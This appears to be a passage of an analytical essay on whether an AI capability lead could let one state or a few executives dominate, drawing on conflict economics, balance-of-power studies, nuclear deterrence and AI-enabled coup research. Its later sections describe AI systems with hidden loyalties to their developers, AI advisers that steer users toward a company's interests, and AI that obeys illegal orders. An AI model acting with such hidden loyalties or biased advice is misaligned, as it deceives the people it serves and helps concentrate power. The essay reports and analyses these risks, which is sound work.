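Others are still working out what to prepare for. *AI National Security Scenarios* reports on a 2025 workshop that Canada's Privy Council Office hosted with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. Its main conclusion was that governments must plan for a full range of possibilities, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. One risk it listed was that countries that adopt AI too slowly would decline economically and militarily relative to others. This risk gives middle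 powers a reason to buy the leader's AI quickly, even though each purchase helps pay for the leader's next model.

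## Military advantage, deterrence and coalitions of the weaker

A country can buy the leader's AI for years and still refuse the leader's demands. The leader has power over that country only if it can get something the country doesn't want to give, such as territory, minerals or the closure of the country's own AI projects. Governments settle most such demands without war because both sides have some idea of who would win. A capability lead lets the leader coerce a weaker country when that country expects to lose more by resisting than by giving in.

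### How decisive an advantage is

Economists represent a fight with a contest function, a formula that converts each side's strength into its chance of winning. The economist Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared two kinds. The more common one depends on the ratio between the two sides' strengths:

chance that side 1 wins = F1^m / (F1^m + F2^m)

Here F1 and F2 are the forces the two sides commit, and m measures how decisive an advantage is. A side that is twice as strong wins two times out of three when m is 1, and 32 times out of 33 when m is 5. When m is very large, the stronger side almost always wins, even if its advantage is narrow.

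Suppose a leader has 40% of the world's military strength and two followers have 30% each.

| m | Leader beats one follower | Leader beats both together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 31% |
| 5 | 81% | 12% |
| 10 | 95% | 2% |

A higher m helps the leader against one follower but hurts it against both together. When m is 5, the leader's advantage is probably enough if the followers stay apart but probably useless if they join forces, so the outcome depends on the followers' coordination rather than the leader's.

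The leader gains even if the second follower just waits. Suppose the leader attacks one follower first and, if it wins, takes over that country's forces without losing any of its own. It then has 70% of the forces against the other follower's 30% and a 99% chance of winning the next war, so its chance of defeating both in turn is about 80%. A real war would wear the winner down, so 80% is too optimistic.

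Hirshleifer mentions that one could also multiply each side's forces by a number for their effectiveness, which is a natural way to include better AI. If AI made the leader's forces 1.5 times as effective, its 40 would count as 60 and it would have an even chance of winning against both followers together. If they were twice as effective, its chance would be 81%. A big enough gap in effectiveness therefore suffices even against united followers. Allies also rarely coordinate fully, and if these two could use only two thirds of their joint strength, the leader would have an even chance without better AI.

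Nobody has measured m for a war between countries with advanced AI. Hirshleifer thought the ratio formula suited an open battlefield with good information and weapons that keep working. He preferred a formula based on the difference between the two forces when the weaker side has places to hide or the winner gets tired and distracted. Under the difference formula, a side that doesn't fight still keeps something, because finding and seizing everything takes effort even when nobody resists.

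Under the difference formula, one side may also submit without a fight. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, two equally effective sides compete for a prize that one values at 400 and the other at 100. The first side commits about 66 units of effort. The second does best to commit nothing, because it values the prize less, and it still keeps about 7% of the prize. If both valued the prize at 100, neither would arm.

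In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer (1995) later concluded that rivals with no authority above them can stay independent only if the decisiveness of conflict, m, is low enough and each of them earns enough to survive. Otherwise the arrangement may give way to a hierarchy. If AI raised m, weaker states might therefore lose their independence even if no government had set out to dominate them.

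### Whether weaker states combine

Balancing means that weaker states arm or ally to stop the strongest from dominating. Many scholars of international relations expect it whenever one state threatens to control the rest, but their evidence comes mostly from modern Europe. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) and a companion book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), examine cases beyond it. The book covers Assyria and its neighbours, the rise of Rome, ancient India and China, the Americas before and after European conquest, and East Asia up to 1900, among other cases. Again and again, one state came to control the foreign policy of most of the others.

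Kaufman and colleagues offer several explanations, including free riding. A state that does nothing still benefits if others stop the rising power, so each has a reason to leave the fighting to others. That reason is strongest for distant states, because the rising power's neighbours are in greater danger and can fight closer to home.

Governments may also recognise the threat too late or misjudge where it comes from. States that unite against an old hegemon can help a new one rise. A country that helped China against the United States today, or the reverse, might turn out to have helped the eventual winner. AI could make the threat even harder to recognise. Winter-Levy told Rodriguez that other countries might not know if the United States suddenly became much better at analysing the intelligence it already collects, but they would notice if it filled the ocean with sensors or built huge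 missile defences. Followers therefore get less warning while a lead is confined to data centres than once it requires new factories.

Finally, a rising power can bribe some potential opponents, for instance with a share of the conquests. An AI leader might offer chips or access to its best models. In the example with three countries, bribing just one follower would raise the leader's chance of winning from 12% to 81%.

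Bribery requires planning, so a case where balancing failed doesn't necessarily show that superior strength was enough. The cases do support Kokotajlo's assumption that followers may fail to organise in time. But they are an imperfect guide to AI, partly because ancient empires grew richer by seizing farmland, whereas a country that seized ASML's factories would still need the company's engineers and suppliers.

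Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, studied five centuries of alliances and found that European states often allied against a power that threatened to dominate the continent, but much less often against the leading sea power. As power at sea became more concentrated, opposing coalitions became rarer and smaller, and states allied with the leader more often than against it. Levy and Thompson argue that sea powers attract less opposition because they want access to markets more than they want other great powers' territory.

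An AI leader that sold useful services and left borders alone might look more like a sea power than a continental conqueror. In that case many countries would probably prefer to be its customers, at least until it asked for something they didn't want to give.

*W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (Duck of Minerva, 2009), by a scholar who reviewed four books on balancing, concludes that the stronger versions of balance-of-power theory can't survive the evidence. It suggests that a weaker version might, in which states try to balance but often fail to produce a balance.

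### Keeping a winning bloc together

A leader with less than half of the world's strength could also form its own bloc. But a majority of the bloc could later exclude the rest, a problem Davidson raised in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. If majorities kept excluding others for as long as they could, only two of the 100 equal actors in his example would be left.

War would require a larger bloc than economic competition does. A bloc with 51% of the world's resources can outgrow the rest of the world, but with m at 5 it would have only a 55% chance of winning a war against it. With two thirds of the resources, its chance would be 97%.

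Foresight may discourage people from forming the first bloc, but it can also hold a bloc together. Suppose all actors are equally strong. In a group of two, neither can exclude the other. In a group of three, any two can exclude the third and are then safe. In a group of four, it takes three to exclude one, but two of those three could then exclude the last. Whoever expects to be excluded next will refuse to help, so all four stay. A group of five, six or seven isn't stable, because four of its members can exclude the rest and be safe afterwards.

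The same reasoning gives safe sizes of 8, 16, 32 and 64. So in a group of 100, 64 members could exclude the other 36 and have no reason to fear one another. A bloc of 51 would be unsafe, because 32 of its members could then exclude the other 19.

This calculation assumes that everyone is equally strong, foresees every step and knows who the next victim would be. Real countries don't meet these assumptions, so the number 64 can't be used to estimate how many allies a leader would need. But a member of a large bloc may stay loyal because it fears what a smaller bloc would do next. This fear might hold the bloc together without anybody organising it, unlike the shared ideology, binding promises or national government that Davidson relied on.

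### How many years ahead a conqueror must be

Kokotajlo tried to connect the length of a technological lead to the chance of victory. He borrowed the Elo system from chess, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about 90% of the time. To get the same odds from the ratio formula, a country would need about 1.6 times its opponent's strength if m is 5, but ten times if m is 1.

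He then claimed that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest country was at least 400 points above the entire world of 30 years earlier. For example, he said that iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, by which he meant roughly that one ship of the new type could defeat all the old ones combined. He made a similar claim about aircraft built 30 years apart.

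No country got 30 years ahead of all the others. Kokotajlo noted that any great power of 1910 could have taken over all of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers hadn't resisted. So his evidence of one-sided conquest is about targets that were far behind the conqueror. The great powers were much closer to one another in technology, and they kept one another in check.

Kokotajlo's estimate that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough with AI depends on the 30-year figure. That figure is open to doubt because an army needs supplies as well as technology. Kokotajlo had estimated that 1939 Germany, moved back to 1910, would be about 400 points above the entire world. A commenter replied that it would run out of fuel and munitions, and that the Europe of 1910 couldn't make enough fuel and steel of the right quality to resupply it. Kokotajlo thought Germany could conquer western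 Europe before its economy collapsed, or reorganise its economy within a year or two. When the commenter held to his view, Kokotajlo conceded he might be wrong.

An AI leader's weapon designs might improve 100 times as fast as before without its factories speeding up as much. The political scientist James Fearon raises this problem in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He writes that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, and that an army then has to make thousands of further decisions before it can use the swarm. If production and training speed up much less than research, a four-month lead in design may not put many new weapons in the field. But a few could still be enough if each could defeat a whole fleet of old ones.

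Winning battles also doesn't guarantee control. When the United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001, most of the serious weapons there dated from a war that had ended in 1989. The Americans had an enormous technological advantage and still failed to impose the government they wanted. AI might make occupation easier by allowing continuous surveillance and replacing soldiers with robots, but nobody has yet tried this on a hostile country.

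### Nuclear weapons

A country with nuclear weapons can deter a much stronger one without allies. Fearon argues that before such weapons existed, a state as small and poor as North Korea would have been nearly helpless against a determined major power unless another major power protected it. Now no country can safely invade North Korea, and American superiority hasn't even made it give up its weapons programme.

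Fearon compares conventional war between great powers to a wrestling match, which depends on size, strength and skill. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome, as in Hirshleifer's example of the prize. Kim Jong Un plausibly cares more about keeping power than any foreign government cares about removing him. Fearon concludes that even massive economic growth from AI wouldn't let a country conquer a nuclear-armed opponent.

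His conclusion holds only while the opponent has a second-strike capability, meaning that it can survive a nuclear attack and reply with a devastating one. Nikita Lalwani, a former technology director at the White House's National Security Council, told Rodriguez that a leader could try to remove this capability in three ways:

- destroy all of the opponent's nuclear weapons at once;
- disable the networks that carry the order to fire;
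- build missile defences good enough to stop whatever the opponent launches.

Missile submarines are probably the hardest weapons to find. Winter-Levy explained that radar barely works in seawater, that the ocean is full of other noise, and that submarines are quiet enough to collide with one another by accident. An attacker would have to find all of them at the same time. If ten are at sea and the attacker has an independent 95% chance of destroying each, it destroys all ten only about 60% of the time, and a single survivor might carry as many as 200 warheads. The attacker's odds would be better if one breakthrough exposed every submarine, because it would then tend to find all of them or none.

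AI looks more useful against road-mobile missile launchers, because spotting them in satellite images is a typical pattern-recognition problem. Defenders can respond with decoys, faster vehicles or netting over the roads. Attacking command networks may be the most promising method, though the effects could be temporary. In every case, the attacker can't rehearse on the real target, so a president would have to rely on a prediction that the attack would work, and risk losing cities to retaliation if it didn't.

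Amadori and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expects the military advantage from superintelligent AI to be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". He suggests that robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Fearon answers that nuclear weapons don't have to arrive by missile. A threatened country could smuggle small bombs into the leading country's cities, as criminals smuggle drugs, or hide weapons on the seabed.

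Fearon acknowledges that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control the weapons, though he considers highly effective mind control fanciful. He also objects that no policy could protect against AI if we may assume it has any ability the laws of physics allow.

Winter-Levy said that AI might improve faster than a threatened country can change its defences, leaving that country dangerously vulnerable for a time. The leader's own institutions would also need time to test and adopt what its AI had invented. For a short lead to overcome deterrence, the leader's government would have to be willing to gamble on a first strike before its rivals adapted.

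Only nine countries have nuclear weapons. The others would have to build their own or rely on an ally's promise, and an American ally can't rely on American weapons to deter the United States. Fearon accepts that AI could help a leader take territory from countries without nuclear weapons, as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. It might also help in a fight over land that a nuclear power doesn't consider vital. A nuclear threat is also of little use against a leader that outgrows everyone else economically, because no single sale or new factory would justify a nuclear war.

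### Sabotage before the lead becomes decisive

A country that expects a rival's AI to defeat its deterrent has a reason to act before that happens. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that if one state made a bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. The rivals might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs, and could go as far as bombing data centres. Each state, expecting this, should hold back from the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction.

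If the threat works, it makes balancing easier, because one capable follower could stop the leader without assembling a coalition. But it doesn't remove free riding, because the country that attacks risks retaliation while every other follower shares the benefit. The attacker also has to find out about the project in time. Sabotage may only delay the leader, and a follower six months behind would have to cause a six-month delay just to catch up. The leader can also sabotage its followers, and if its AI is better at hacking, it may do more damage than it suffers.

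Fearon's argument also undermines the case for sabotage. If AI can't overcome nuclear deterrence, being second isn't catastrophic for a nuclear power, and attacking another nuclear power's data centres would be a reckless way to avoid being second. But in another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller warns that fear of a disarming strike could provoke a preventive attack even if such a strike is technically impossible.

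Mueller considers how a leader might discourage attacks by protecting or hiding its data centres, threatening to retaliate, or reassuring its rivals, for instance by sharing technology. Threats work poorly against covert sabotage, because the victim may not know who did it, or even that the failure was deliberate. Hiding the data centres makes them harder to attack, but it also makes it harder for rivals to check that the leader isn't making a bid for dominance. Sarah Kreps thinks such uncertainty is the main danger, and that a faster and more open race might be safer than a long period of guessing.

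Root reaches a bleak result with a formal model of the race between the United States and China. The model begins as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both do worse than if they had cooperated. Suppose, for example, that each country gains 3 points if neither sabotages the other and 1 if both do. If only one does, it gains 4 and the other gains nothing. Each country therefore gains one point more by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so both choose sabotage and end up with 1 point instead of 3.

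In Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's proposal, the threat of sabotage should deter a bid for dominance, so that nobody has to carry out the sabotage. In Root's basic game, however, both countries do carry it out. Adding decisive new weapons, repeated rounds or the option of a first strike makes the rivalry worse. The result for repeated rounds is surprising, because repetition often helps players cooperate by letting them punish a cheat later. A country that expected a breakthrough to end the contest might not count on having that chance.

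Root's game has only two players, so it can't show whether several weaker countries would join forces, or whether one would leave the sabotage to another. It allows for cooperation against shared dangers. Fearon, too, expects the United States and China to have a common interest in keeping AI-designed biological weapons away from terrorists, though he thinks AI's many civilian uses would make this extremely difficult.

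Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. It would make military AI systems recognisably different from civilian ones, for example through separate hardware, so that rivals could monitor them without exposing all their other secrets. That could reduce the fear that leads to preventive attacks. But the members would write the rules and could shut others out of profitable markets, so the cartel might also make the leaders harder for everyone else to catch.

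## How few people could command the leading firm or state

Even if a country overpowered every rival, its government would still depend on its own soldiers, officials and taxpayers, any of whom might refuse to cooperate. How few people could rule the country therefore depends partly on how many others they would still need.

### The people a large project needs

The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million to run its business, according to *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar's profile for the career-advice group 80,000 Hours. Whoever leads an organisation that large has to convince the staff that the work is good, or at least acceptable.

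Rulers depend on others in the same way. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways police and soldiers restrain a government. They may overthrow a government that badly harms the part of the population they come from, or let somebody else overthrow it. They can also refuse a particular order.

Even rare refusals make a large conspiracy very hard to carry out. Suppose an illegal plan fails if anyone involved reports it, and each person independently has a 1% chance of doing so.

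| People needed | Chance that nobody reports the plan |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% |

Real people influence one another's decisions. Soldiers in established democracies stay loyal partly because they expect other soldiers to. Once they think a coup has succeeded, they can give in for the same reason. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough to take over a country because they kept other forces from intervening.

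AI could replace many of the people who might refuse. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar said that a billionaire who wants more work done today has to find willing people with the right skills. Organisations also become inefficient above a certain size. Someone with enough chips could instead make more copies of an AI worker. The coups report estimates that by 2030 an AI company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies, if each were as efficient as a human brain.

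A thousand copies of one model also tend to respond to the same order in the same way, so they behave more like one person than a thousand. Probably none of them will refuse if the developer has trained the model to obey, though a would-be dictator may get no help from any copy of a model trained to reject illegal orders. The coups report recommends that armed forces buy AI from several providers, which would restore some of the independence of human staff.

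### How a lead could create its own coordinated actor

Davidson's argument that a lead isn't enough depends on how hard it is to make a country act on one plan. An AI system trained to carry out presidential decisions would make that easier. It would presumably have issued the curbs on Megaspeed the first time President Trump approved them, whereas the Commerce Department reportedly stalled. (It might also have said nothing about the risk of a trade war.)

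A country with good enough AI might therefore become a coordinated actor because of its AI. The coordination that Davidson treats as a condition for dominance would then be an effect of the lead. So a capability lead could suffice, but only if it first gave somebody the means to organise everyone else.

A handful of people could probably command a company before they could command a country, because a chief executive can already give orders to the whole firm. As AI takes over more of a developer's research, which Anthropic reports is already happening, fewer employees need to agree with what their company is doing or even know about it.

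However, capable AI makes coordination easier whether or not its owner is ahead. Followers with AI nearly as good as the leader's could use it to run their own ministries or to organise an embargo. The leader gains an advantage over them only if its AI can do something theirs can't, or if it puts AI to work in government much sooner.

Similarly, Hadshar says in the interview that a head of state could fill the government and the army with personally loyal AI systems. This would require very capable AI, but it could happen even if several companies' systems were about equally capable. The failures in that case would be weakened democratic institutions and the lack of an agreement among the companies on what they won't sell.

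### Seizing power on purpose

The coups report considers people who deliberately use AI to take over a state, and it describes exclusive access as one danger. Only a few developers work at the frontier, and fewer people at each may get to use the best models as AI takes over research and companies restrict access to dangerous abilities. Those restrictions might not apply to a chief executive who demanded unmonitored access, or to a head of state who cited national security. Such a person could use AI for strategy, persuasion and hacking that nobody else could match. If everyone had equally good AI, different groups could keep one another in check.

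Another danger is military AI that openly obeys one official, because it might follow illegal orders. This obedience can seem reasonable, since heads of state often command the armed forces. In one of the report's examples, an army rushing to keep up with a rival deploys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which comes first. This mistake can make a coup possible even if nobody who bought the robots wants one.

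AI systems might also have a hidden principal, someone they secretly serve while appearing to serve their owner. According to the report, this would most likely be an executive at the company that built them. Secretly building in such loyalty would be very difficult today, according to the report, because it takes a lot of technical work and is easy to discover. It could become easier once AI systems develop their successors with few people watching.

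The size of the lead matters most for hidden loyalties. Hadshar pointed out in the interview that if one company is far ahead, only its own AI may be good enough to inspect the systems it sells to the army. When competitors are close behind, outsiders can use comparable tools to check those systems.

*The easiest pathway to control is through executive power*, a LessWrong post, argues that people who worry about elaborate plots to seize power underestimate how much power the American president and China's general secretary already hold. It says leaders such as Vladimir Putin and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan hollowed out electoral systems through quasi-legal steps, without military force. Each step only had to be ambiguous enough that potential opponents found it safer to do nothing. The post also argues that an AI company probably couldn't build its own armed force before the government noticed,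 so a company seeking power would do better to win over the state.

The post argues that stable democracies' record of avoiding coups is less reassuring than it looks, since Chile was a stable democracy until its 1973 coup. It adds that rapid AI progress would weaken the usual reasons for restraint. A president who expects to face voters in two years, or to answer to a successor, has reason to be careful, but much less reason if the next few months could decide who holds power permanently.

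### A coup as a way to coordinate a country

Davidson thinks the United States lacks the aim and the control it would need to coordinate nationally and block diffusion, but suggests in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* that a coup could supply both. A small group that had seized power might want to dominate the world for its own sake, and with obedient AI systems it wouldn't need the consent of the public or of exporters.

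This would have to happen while the country was still ahead. Hadshar's interviewer objected that armies adopt new technology slowly. Hadshar answered that competition can speed them up, citing the Manhattan Project as a fairly fast example. But by her account that project took four or five years, and recent leads in AI have lasted months. If an army took years to replace its soldiers with robots, the followers would have similar AI well before anyone could use the robots to seize the government. The sequence Davidson describes therefore needs either a much longer lead or AI that speeds up deployment as much as research.

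Taking over one country also doesn't determine how other countries respond. The LessWrong post says the result might be a standoff or an arms race between major powers. A coup might help the trailing countries unite, because a group that had just seized power in the leading country would be harder to trust than the government it replaced.

### Losing power without a coup

Besides power grabs, the routes in Hadshar's profile include economic forces, which could make some people rich enough to bypass existing institutions, and "epistemic interference", which would keep everyone else from understanding what was happening.

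Part of the economic route is that governments could lose a reason to look after their citizens. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that a state builds schools and maintains fair courts largely because productive people pay more tax. That reason would disappear if AI did the work and AI companies paid the taxes. Parents might still want human teachers for their children, but the state would no longer earn anything by paying for schools.

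Drago and Laine compare this to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. They expect AI to have a stronger effect, because oil runs out and people still have to pump it. Competition between states could make things worse, since a country that taxed AI companies to support its citizens might fall behind one that didn't.

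Kulveit and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the whole economy and to culture. Workers receive about 60% of American output, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it, so human wants still largely determine what companies produce. That influence could shrink without any politician or executive intending it. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on close human oversight to lose business to those that let AI decide. Voters might try to protect their jobs by law, but the companies that gained from automation could use their growing wealth to influence both the law and public opinion.

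But this process might not leave a few people in charge, because power might pass to AI systems instead, a possibility Kulveit and colleagues also consider. Hadshar calls this a power shift if no one system dominates. The argument from Kulveit and colleagues supports an emergent concentration of power only if a few people still control the AI. Drago and Laine think powerful organisations will probably stay under human control, at least for a while.

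*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Their argument depends on AI replacing people almost everywhere. If progress stalled while people still did much of the essential work, they would keep some ability to strike or withhold taxes.

Epistemic interference could stop people from using that ability. Hadshar worries that people will rely on AI advisers that favour the companies that built them, either because somebody trained them that way or because nobody checked. Events might also move too fast for anyone without the best AI to follow. She calls epistemic interference the least studied of her routes and doubts that it would produce extreme concentration by itself. It would mainly make the other routes harder to resist.

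### The Apex AI scenario

Hadshar's profile includes an invented story that combines all of this. In 2029 a company called Apex AI builds a system that does AI research as well as human scientists. By 2035 the executives of Apex and a competitor, Paradox, effectively decide American policy.

| Date | Step | Who planned it |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | Apex automates AI research and pulls ahead | Apex, as a business |
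| Soon after | The government puts all American AI development under a council of officials and executives | The government, to keep China from overtaking |
| Soon after | Apex gets three of the council's nine seats and supplies its security systems and AI advisers | Apex |
| By 2032 | AI companies provide most federal tax revenue, and unemployment rises | Nobody |
| By 2032 | The president's plan to block a merger of Apex and Paradox fails after the council's AI predicts economic collapse | Unclear |
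| By 2032 | People's own AI advisers tell them the merger is in the national interest | Unclear |
| By 2035 | Executives use their AI systems to steer every major decision | The executives |

The two unclear steps depend on how the AI systems came to favour Apex. If an executive ordered it, this is an example of hidden loyalty. The systems could also have picked up the bias in training without anyone intending it, in which case Apex was lucky. The president and the public would see the same thing either way.

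Apex's lead alone doesn't secure its position, because competitors, including Chinese ones, begin their own rapid improvement within months. To beat China, the government then puts American developers under a council that depends on Apex's technology, which also makes the private company's temporary lead more durable.

The story is much less convincing about the rest of the world. By 2035 the American economy has tripled while other countries have stagnated, and Hadshar doesn't explain why China, which was only months behind, stagnated too. In that situation, Davidson would expect the technology to spread unless somebody stopped it.

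### Why power might stay spread out

Almost everyone, including most people who are powerful now, would lose if a handful of people made all the important decisions. Hadshar finds this encouraging, but she doubts that a shared interest is enough to prevent it. People may have too little time to respond, or may be preoccupied with war and unemployment. Some may accept a bribe. Anyone who owns shares could become so rich from AI that they see little reason to fight for political rights. Others may free-ride, as weaker states do when they leave it to others to balance against a stronger one.

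There may be a period when ordinary people have more leverage than they do now. If AI takes over office work before robots can do manual work, manual workers would become more valuable for a while. Hadshar thinks people could use that time to strengthen their institutions.

Institutions may also adapt without such a push. Hadshar expects governments to redistribute some of the gains from AI, but she considers handouts less secure than wages because people who live on benefits, unlike workers, cannot strike if their government abuses them. Courts and elections also work over months or years. In *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, she adds that once one check on power has weakened, the others become easier to remove. For example, a government that already controls most of the wealth and information could more easily ignore the law.

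New safeguards could make up for some of this. The coups report recommends that developers train AI to follow the law, test it for hidden loyalties and protect it from tampering by their own senior executives. A determined leader might remove many of these protections, but the report argues that leaders may think about seizing power only when they see a clear opportunity, so safeguards could keep them from forming the ambition as well as from acting on it. If that is right, a large lead without safeguards might also make leaders want to seize power.

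Disobedient AI also provides some protection at present, because anyone planning a coup would have to worry that an unreliable model, such as the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, might act against them. Hadshar's profile lists this among the reasons power might stay distributed. But developers are trying hard to make models reliable, and a model that reliably follows orders would also be more useful to a dictator, unless its developer had trained it to refuse illegal ones.

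Another hope is that AI will become available to everyone. Drago and Laine contrast bronze with iron. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could have bronze weapons, and that elite dominated the battlefield. Ironworking later made it possible to arm many ordinary soldiers, and power became less centralised.

AI has something in common with both. Anyone with suitable hardware can run a very capable open-weight model, but a few American companies own most of the computing power and could run far more copies. Hadshar similarly argues that even with wide access to excellent AI, ordinary people may still be far weaker than organisations with better models, more data and millions more copies. Even if several companies were equally advanced, power could still rest with a small group of their executives.

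Norway is an encouraging precedent. It was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil, and it remained one. Its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. A commenter on Hadshar's notes argued that Norway is the right comparison for countries that are already rich and democratic, and expected it to stay democratic even if oil made up 95% of its economy, but admitted that this is a sample of one. Drago and Laine cite a broader study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already relatively democratic did not.

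Hadshar is doubtful because of the amount of money involved. She estimates that oil provides about 30% of the Norwegian government's revenue, compared with about 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. She expects AI to eventually provide all government revenue, one way or another, which is far more than Norway's institutions have had to withstand.

Even a heavy dependence on oil doesn't determine the outcome. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, and both had long-ruling autocrats. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine cite work by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who attribute Oman's generosity to its rulers' fear of revolt. AI could weaken that incentive, because a government with constant surveillance and autonomous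 drones would have much less reason to fear a revolt.

Drago and Laine suggest watching whether rich countries come to depend on corporate taxes as heavily as oil states depend on oil, which they would take as a sign of the intelligence curse. In 2022, corporate taxes made up an average of 11.5% of government revenue across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.
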